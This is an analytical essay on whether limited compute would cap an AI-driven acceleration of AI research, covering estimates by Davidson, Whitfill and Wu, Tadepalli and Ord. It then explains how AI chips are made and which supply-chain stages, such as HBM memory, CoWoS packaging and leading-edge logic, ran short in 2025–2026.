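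Davidson's most important reply is that the experiments research depends on can come to need less compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that these models grow as software improves. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential, but it did not.

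That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because total compute and the number of researchers were both growing fast during those ten years. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Growth in compute and staff could have hidden a shortage of large experiments, and on a fixed stock of chips, compute would stop growing. Still, researchers did learn a great deal from experiments much smaller than the models those experiments were meant to improve.

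Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. An r of −0.4 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers, set to work today, could not make AI software improve even six times faster. He thinks they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, tune every layer of the software and come up with much better ideas. Savings like these multiply, so three improvements of a factor of three would allow 27 times as many experiments. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts r between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and says that a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling. Some of the savings are also limited, since chips can't run faster than their peak speed.

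Finally, some ways to make AI better may need few large experiments, such as improving the software around a finished model so that it works better as an agent. Limited compute prevents an intelligence explosion only if it blocks every way to make AI better. That is logically sound, but for an explosion to happen, one of these methods would have to produce very large gains by itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine made useful gains by improving agent software, but a coding test with a maximum score of 100% can't show whether this approach could produce much larger ones.

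### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, pay, training compute and the cost of renting chips. The elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large increase means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

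Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and compute per researcher rose even faster. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which would mean that fixed compute puts no ceiling on the pace of research.

They then repeated the calculation assuming that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They counted the number of frontier-sized experiments by dividing research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. Each operation had become cheaper, but frontier runs had grown so much that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

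The same purchases therefore appear to show easy substitution when compute is counted in FLOP and none when it is counted in frontier-sized experiments. Davidson and the sceptics disagree in the same way. Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. In favour of the frontier version, adding the size of frontier runs should not have changed the result if raw compute were the right measure, but it changed it completely. However, the frontier version relies on worse data. Because companies don't publish their research compute, Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs they were studying, never changed.

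The one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The error cancels out only if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

Whitfill and Wu also include a number for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind leaves the elasticity unchanged, but one that keeps growing as AI researchers improve would loosen the limit. Davidson's case for smaller experiments therefore depends on whether the experiments can keep shrinking relative to the models they are meant to improve.

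### How fast software improves

Any forecast for a fixed stock of chips needs an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, meaning how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered early estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli uses several newer ones in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

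| Measure | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1× | Tadepalli |
| Training image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Eth and Davidson |
| Training a model to GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | 2.5× | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Language-model training, all gains | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | Tadepalli |
| Running models at a fixed score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | Tadepalli |
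| All of model development | varies | 3.5× to 10× | Cunningham and colleagues |

Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. They chose a figure between two other estimates. In one, training efficiency doubles every eight months, but this leaves out gains made after the main training run. In the other, the cost of running models halves about every four months, but this includes some savings from cheaper hardware. Individual techniques for prompting a finished model, fine-tuning it or giving it tools often improve it in a particular area as much as five times more training compute would.

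The gap between the first and fourth rows of the table matters most for a fixed stock of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the size of modern models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700 to that gain, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the 11 years.

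When the number of chips is fixed, a company can keep enlarging its training runs only by letting them take longer, so past rates of progress may overstate what it could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it, so capability stops rising soon after compute does. More hopefully, they suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because compute was growing, and that they would look for other kinds on fixed hardware. Nobody has tried doing research on fixed hardware at the frontier, where compute has never stopped growing.

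### When a speed-up sustains itself

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, which speeds up the search for even better software. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson compare these two effects using the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the return is above 1, doubling research effort lets the same chips run more than twice as many AI researchers. That is more than enough for the next doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. They conclude that the return is probably above 1. Tadepalli lists their range as 1 to 4, and the central values of other published estimates fall between 0.8 and 1.9.

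This reasoning assumes that research effort rises in proportion to AI labour, which is true only if the number of experiments grows as fast. Suppose better software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If it also halves the compute each experiment needs, both inputs double and so does effort. If each experiment needs as much compute as before, only labour doubles. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, doubling labour alone raises effort by 40% at today's level of labour, but by only 14% once labour is a thousand times that level.

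On those assumptions, even a return of 4 would sustain the acceleration only until labour reached about 240 times today's level. The company with 150,000 agents would start beyond that point, so its speed-up would never sustain itself. Its pace of research would jump almost ninefold when the agents took over, then gradually decline as ideas got harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, growth can accelerate without limit only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, and by enough that a constant team of human researchers would already have caused this acceleration. They consider this fairly implausible. Their result does not rule out a large, temporary acceleration.

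#### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration is already sustaining itself. They follow the loop from software to capability to research and back to software, and multiply the strength of each link:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each doubling of effective compute has historically added about 4.5 points, so the last term is about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 / 6.5).

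The actual figure is much harder to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points below Claude Opus 4.8. In 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's own staff, surveyed for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half, but effort would have to double to keep up the pace.

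Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average, and AI's contribution has been growing, so the recent figure could be higher. If half of the gain, a doubling, had come from the last four of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point. The threshold could also be lower, because it depends on the estimate of software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold while research inputs still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

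The calculation may use too low a growth rate for research inputs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs grew faster for the same progress, the return on them is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is useful for showing what someone would have to measure, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold is still some way off.

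#### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity. In a model that does so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. Research output depends on all of them, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing too little of another.

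AI progress then helps research in two ways. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself:

- If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything back. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research effort about sixfold. On 90% of tasks it would raise it about 370-fold.
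- If only capability improves, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Total effort can't exceed what the human and AI researchers together supply, and that total stays fixed.

Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms. This gives a return of 1.07, which barely meets the condition of a return above 1.

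Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the trend to software and the rest to more compute, and gets a return of 3.45, well above 1.

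All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone was fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which was true in 80% of the combinations.

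The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth. Using single rows of the efficiency table would give returns ranging from 0.1, for gains that don't depend on scale, to 2.7, for tenfold progress a year.

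Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out training compute and experiment compute, and he says experiment compute is one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Adding a limit on experiments could only make acceleration harder to sustain. The model also leaves out full automation and the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing research directions, either of which could make acceleration easier to sustain. His result is therefore about whether AI labour can keep multiplying, and it doesn't settle Davidson's objection about experiments.

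The 49% is compatible with Davidson's 10–40% because Tadepalli counts any lasting self-sustained acceleration as an explosion, however slow, while Davidson requires a 100,000-fold gain within a year.

### How far it goes before it stalls

In the feedback loop of AI progress, each system helps to build a better successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how long each round of this loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Most economic models replace the rounds with continuous growth, and in such models, growth that keeps outpacing an exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Few people who use the models take the infinity literally, but it makes growth just before that date look extremely fast.

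If growth happens in separate rounds, it can reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds shrink towards zero length. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined such a process in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings have happened after four years. If no round could take less than a month, the process would stop accelerating once it reached 12 doublings a year, a 4,096-fold annual gain.

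On a fixed stock of chips, each round of AI improvement very likely has a minimum length. If every round needed a frontier training run, which takes 100,000 H100s about 19 days, a company with that many chips could complete at most 19 rounds a year, even if its researchers needed no time between runs. To reach Davidson's 100,000-fold gain in a year, each round would have to improve efficiency 1.8-fold. If testing and training took three months per round, each would have to improve it 18-fold.

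A company could shorten its rounds by training more efficiently, as Eth and Davidson suggest. Software that halves the compute needed for training can produce an equally good model in half the time. But the company can't also use the same gain to train a better model in the original time.

Some loops are much faster than this. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this short burst of improvement a growth spurt. Suppose half of a system's compute goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, the system would be only twice as efficient. They expect spurts where software can easily check the results, as when an agent makes a program run faster. Work on designing better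 kinds of models is harder to check and may speed up less.

A spurt can also be narrow. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, and at similar tasks in mathematics and programming, but make little progress on work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues show that the acceleration could still sustain itself, because the loop depends only on the skills used in AI research. Effective compute could then rise a thousandfold with a much smaller effect on the rest of the economy.

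Ord sketches a course he considers plausible for a full explosion. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, faster than the initial one, and finally levels off. That might happen at the best that any software could do on the available chips, or well before that, for example at the limits of neural networks or of the available training data. None of the models discussed here predicts where that level is. In most of them, ideas get steadily harder to find but never run out, so progress has no upper limit.

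Measurements taken along the way would not settle whether growth will keep accelerating either, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside it. A return of 1.07 or a gain of 9% per point describes the loop only around 2026. Ord would also track the generation time, and suggests that governments could require AI companies to report it.

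He does not find the obstacles to an explosion especially reassuring. At r = −0.2, the formula gives roughly a tenfold speed-up in automated research for a thousandfold increase in labour. Even that would bring a decade of progress at the old rate every year.

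## How AI chips are made and which stage runs short

Each increase in research labour brings a smaller gain than the last if the stock of chips is fixed, so a company that had automated its research would soon want more hardware. Manufacturers make that hardware by printing logic circuits, stacking memory, joining the two in one package and building the packages into racks. Different factories handle each stage, and a shortage at any stage limits how many finished chips the industry can deliver.

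### Printing the logic wafers

The logic is the part of a chip that calculates. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, sometimes with partners, but TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic for all of their leading chips.

TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and etch material away or add more where the pattern allows. They repeat this for dozens of layers, which takes months. Printing the finest layers requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

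Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 5 or 3 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A lower number means smaller transistors, though the number no longer matches the size of any particular part. Nvidia's B200 is made with a process in the 5 nm family. Google's TPUv7 and Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, use 3 nm.

TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it makes, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates the number by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical wafer price, $17,500 for 5 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm. It assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity, which gives a world total of about 3.8 million wafers in 2025, up from 2.5 million in 2024. Its quarterly figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4% to 13% higher than those from a separate count by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

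### Cutting and testing the dies

A finished wafer carries dozens of copies of the same circuit. Machines test each copy and saw the wafer into separate pieces, called dies.

AI dies are unusually large. A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 mm² at once, and the dies in Nvidia's biggest chips come close to that limit. To go beyond it, a B200 combines two dies. The number of dies that fit on a wafer is roughly:

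dies per wafer ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second allows for incomplete dies around the edge. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, d is 294 mm, and the wafer holds about 85 − 23 = 62 dies of 800 mm².

Some of those dies won't work. A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain such a flaw than a small one. If flaws fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of dies that work, is:

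yield = e^(−A × fatal flaws per unit area)

With one fatal flaw for every 20 cm² of wafer, an 8 cm² AI die has a yield of 67%, while a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of 95%. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced processes at 50% to 85%. Designers can rescue some flawed dies by including spare circuits and switching off faulty circuits. At a yield of 67%, the wafer provides about 41 good dies, enough for 20 B200s.

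### Stacking the memory

A logic die has room for only a little memory, so an AI chip keeps most of its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They make it by stacking 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the memory also used in phones and PCs, with thousands of vertical connections running through the stack.

Taller stacks are harder to make. If each layer has a 99% chance of going on correctly, 92% of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 89% of 12-layer ones. At 98% per layer, the figures fall to 85% and 78%. The manufacturers don't publish their actual yields, but SK hynix's yields for its newest generation, HBM4, were better than the company had planned, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026), a Korean report on its October results.

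Each generation of HBM also takes more factory capacity. Samsung expects its next two, HBM4E and HBM5, to have larger dies and more metal wiring steps, which it says will restrict output (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*). Because the dies are larger, a factory gets fewer of them from the same number of wafers.

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars because manufacturers don't report it in gigabytes. It estimates that the world HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Growth in dollars is only a rough guide to growth in memory, since the price per gigabyte differs between generations of HBM.

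### Joining logic and memory

The logic and the memory have to exchange data much faster than an ordinary circuit board allows. TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, the main form of advanced packaging for AI chips, places the two side by side on a thin layer of wiring called an interposer. TSMC makes the interposers on 300 mm wafers too, so analysts also measure packaging capacity in wafers.

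A B200's two logic dies cover about 1,600 mm² of its interposer, and its eight memory stacks cover another 970 mm². With gaps between them, the interposer measures perhaps 2,800 mm², so about 16 fit on a wafer.

Packaging yields are higher than logic yields, but a packaging failure costs more because it also ruins the dies and memory already attached. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95% to 99% for the established version of CoWoS and somewhat lower yields for the version Nvidia adopted for Blackwell chips such as the B200. That version had serious trouble at first, until a change to one of the printing masks fixed it in late 2024. By October 2026, TSMC was mass-producing packages 5.5 times the size of the largest single exposure, with yields above 98%, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

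Packaging capacity has grown quickly. Epoch AI's figures, taken from industry reports, rise from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The number of chips grows more slowly than capacity if packages get bigger. A package of 5.5 exposures is about two thirds larger in area than the B200's, and TSMC plans one of 14 exposures for 2028, with room for up to 20 memory stacks.

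Intel sells an alternative called EMIB, which connects dies through small pieces of silicon set into the base of the package. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes EMIB as proven and in commercial use, but says TSMC is well ahead in high-volume manufacturing.

### From package to rack

Suppliers then test the package and mount it on a circuit board with power-delivery components. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the boards into a rack with processors, networking and cooling.

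Epoch AI's component data covers only the chip and its board, so it doesn't show how much rack-building capacity exists. Some evidence suggests that rack building is getting faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's largest customers brought the first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

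Any shortage has a delayed effect because the later stages take time. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, and that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about two weeks before packaging begins. A packaging shortage in January would therefore affect chip sales in March, and working data centres some months later.

### Wafers and memory for one gigawatt

With Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 for total site power, one gigawatt can run about 333,000 B200s. The components they need follow from the yields above, assuming that 95% of packages work:

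logic wafers = 333,000 × 2 / (62 × 0.67 × 0.95) ≈ 17,000

CoWoS wafers = 333,000 / (16 × 0.95) ≈ 22,000

memory = 333,000 × 192 GB / 0.95 ≈ 67 million GB

Comparing the memory with world supply requires converting it to dollars. Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte for an older generation of HBM. At $15, the memory for a gigawatt costs about $1 billion.

| Component | Needed for one gigawatt of B200s | World supply in 2025 | Share of supply | Gigawatts if all of it went to B200s |
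|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 17,000 | 3.8 million | 0.4% | 225 |
| CoWoS wafers | 22,000 | 640,000 | 3.4% | 29 |
| HBM | $1 billion | $35 billion | 2.9% | 35 |

The die size, flaw rate and memory price are assumptions, so each figure could easily be off by a third. Errors of that size wouldn't change the main comparison. In 2025 the world made enough advanced logic for more than 200 GW of AI chips, but had enough packaging capacity and memory for only about 30 GW.

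The 17,000 logic wafers provide about 840,000 H100e, or roughly 50 per wafer. Applying that ratio to 2025 gives a check on the calculation. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year to around 20 million H100e, so about 13 million were new. At 50 per wafer, they would have needed about 270,000 wafers, or 7% of the year's advanced logic production. Epoch AI's much more detailed model gives about 10%. It makes sense that Epoch AI's figure is higher, because it also counts chips still in production and because many of the chips sold in 2025 were older designs with less compute per wafer.

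### What the shares say about outbidding phones and PCs

Epoch AI estimates how much of each component the four largest designers of AI chips used in 2025:

| Component | All four designers | Nvidia alone | Growth possible by buying all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 10% | 7% | 10× |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 59% | 1.15× |
| HBM | 90% | 69% | 1.11× |

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the shares at over 90% for both packaging and memory, and about 12% for logic. It compared the chips with the supply several weeks or months before they shipped, which was smaller because capacity was growing. Both sets of figures show much larger shares for packaging and memory than for logic.

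The last column of the table shows how far AI companies could expand by outbidding other buyers, without any new factories. To double their use of logic, the four designers would have needed another 10% of the world's wafers. Makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment could have supplied these by giving up a ninth of their own. The designers were already buying nearly all of the packaging and memory.

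They could also afford to bid high for logic. A 5 nm wafer yields the logic for nearly 20 B200s, at a cost of about $900 per B200. Logic made up 13% of the four designers' component spending in 2025, so doubling wafer prices would have raised their total component costs by only 13%.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was by far the largest component cost of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that HBM's share of component spending rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase.

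AI companies can gain more by outbidding other buyers than the share of HBM suggests, though, because they can also compete for the DRAM that goes into it. Memory makers can give more of their factory space to HBM and less to memory for phones and PCs. Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, predicted in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* in spring 2026 that AI's demand for memory would make the following year's smartphones more expensive. But switching a factory to HBM takes extra equipment and yields fewer gigabytes per wafer, so phone and PC makers have to give up more memory than AI companies gain.

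Outbidding other buyers would also get AI designers less than 10× as many logic wafers for the newest chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. If all the logic wafers used for AI chips in 2025 had been 3 nm, they would have made up about 27% of the world's 3 nm supply. AI designers could then have increased their use less than fourfold, even if Apple and every other buyer had given up theirs.

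### Packaging runs short, then memory

Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Some of that capacity went into the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. New US export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, most of them made in the preceding months.

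TSMC then expanded CoWoS quickly, and the four designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. The quarterly shares are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend on when each chip entered packaging. But the drop is consistent with industry reports from mid-2025 of spare stock from the older version of CoWoS, though the version that Blackwell uses remained in short supply.

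By contrast, the four designers' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) purchases rose, from 64–68% throughout 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. This was partly because China left the market. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December.

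The rest came from chips that carry more memory. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, and a B300, which became Nvidia's main product in late 2025, has 288 GB. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled during 2025, while the world market only doubled.

### Memory in 2026

By May 2026, Epoch AI considered SK hynix, Samsung and Micron effectively sold out of memory and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and for the EUV machines to go in them.

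Manufacturers now expect the shortage to last longer. In October, SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). That includes volumes still under negotiation, and signed long-term contracts covered only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. In its results announcement, SK hynix (2026) expected demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is difficult to make and new factories are slow to build.

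Samsung was more cautious about how long the shortage would last. Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) reports that Samsung had already sold out its HBM for 2027. The company expected the gap between demand and supply to widen that year and the market to stay tight through 2028.

Both companies profit when customers and investors believe that memory will stay scarce, so their forecasts deserve some scepticism. Their customers' behaviour is better evidence. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to late October, and Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multi-year memory contracts. Higher prices may explain part of the rise, but a company wouldn't normally promise to buy so much memory so far ahead if it expected a surplus.

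Customers are also changing their chips to stretch the memory supply. SK hynix told investors that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that some were moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The dies in two 12-layer stacks are enough for three 8-layer ones, so these customers can build more AI chips from the same supply. Each chip has less memory, though newer dies that hold more data make up for much of the loss. Press reports identified Nvidia as one of these customers and said that it had also lowered the speed it required from HBM4.

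Agents with long prompts depend heavily on memory. If chip designers respond to the memory shortage by using less or slower memory per chip, the world's capacity to run research agents will grow more slowly than the number of H100 equivalents (H100e).

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) argues instead that the main constraint behind the shortage is now certification, because Nvidia has to approve each supplier's HBM for each generation of chip. Nvidia approved all three suppliers' HBM4 in June, and early estimates gave SK hynix 60% to 70% of the orders. Certification affects which supplier gets orders, but it would limit the total number of AI chips only if an unapproved supplier had HBM that nobody else wanted. That seems unlikely, because all three suppliers are sold out.

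### Leading-edge logic in 2026

Logic chips also became harder to get in 2026, as Epoch AI had expected would happen when AI chips moved to 3 nm. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described demand for advanced processes as extremely strong, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its original target, but it is building several more factories for 3 nm. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers, which shifts capacity without adding to the total.

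TSMC's sales give some idea of how fast 3 nm output has grown. The process brought in 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 25% in the first. If wafers made up about 85% of TSMC's total revenue, as they did in late 2025, TSMC earned about $13 billion from 3 nm wafers that quarter, compared with $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If prices had not changed, it would have sold about 60% more 3 nm wafers than nine months earlier. Prices probably rose, so the true increase was likely smaller.

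The shortage extends beyond TSMC. Samsung, which also makes logic chips for other companies, expected demand to push its production lines at 8 nm and below above 100% of their normal capacity in 2027. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for logic chips, but TSMC may not want to leave its other large customers short. TSMC also faces a tight supply of manufacturing equipment.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was probably in shorter supply than 3 nm wafers in late 2026. TSMC was quickly raising its output of 3 nm wafers, and AI chip designers could still take over supply that was going to other buyers. Customers had asked SK hynix for twice as much HBM as it could make.

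### Signs of easing

The shortage is easing most clearly in packaging. TechSoda cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that demand for CoWoS would exceed supply by only about 10% at the end of 2026, down from 20% early in the year. TrendForce expected capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by then, well above the 90,000 to 110,000 that Epoch AI uses. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS remained strong in October, and in November Nvidia announced a further packaging agreement with the Taiwanese company SPIL.

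The signs of improvement in memory are weaker. SK hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the last quarter of 2026 than in the third, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026), and its new M15X factory was due to reach full output by the end of the year. The forecast covers all DRAM, so it doesn't show how much of the extra memory will be HBM.

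Memory prices were also rising more slowly by October, though SK hynix's average DRAM price still rose by more than 25% in the third quarter. The slowdown was partly because phone and PC makers were buying less at the higher prices. If they keep buying less, memory makers will have more DRAM to turn into HBM.

Nvidia, which sees more of the supply chain than most companies, reported in November that demand still exceeded supply. But it raised its revenue growth forecast for its next financial year from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

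SK hynix is preparing in case the shortage ends sooner than it predicts. It plans to construct its new factory buildings early but open their clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, in stages. It then plans to install equipment only as fast as demand requires.

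## How fast chip factories can be added

A chip factory, or fab, comes into use in stages, so SK hynix can put up buildings early and equip them later. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei told investors that a new fab for logic chips takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach high output. A fab approved at the end of 2026 would therefore reach high output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

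A fab for a manufacturing process that doesn't exist yet takes longer. In July, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. The supply of AI chips in 2030 therefore depends largely on decisions that chipmakers have already made or will make very soon.

### What a fab needs

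A new chip factory needs land, permits, a steady supply of electricity and a great deal of very pure water for rinsing wafers. TSMC gives its newest process priority on its land in Taiwan because the factory's staff have to work closely with the engineers who developed the process. Taiwan's electricity depends partly on imported gas, which makes it vulnerable to supply disruptions. During the Middle East crisis in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May, about six weeks ahead.

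According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab can have 40,000 m² of clean room with 2,000 machines inside. Each machine has about 50 connections for things like power, water and gases, so builders have to install around 100,000 in total.

Machines that print chip patterns take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so companies order them long before the clean room is ready. Epoch AI estimates that adding machines to an existing fab takes about two years, including installation and the ramp to high yield. For a new leading-edge fab, it allows four to five years, close to the upper end of Wei's timetable, partly because permits and other preparation can take a long time.

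Experienced staff are hard to move. SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, where the company has over 90% of its capacity. To staff a fab abroad, TSMC has to train local people, bring in Taiwanese engineers, or both.

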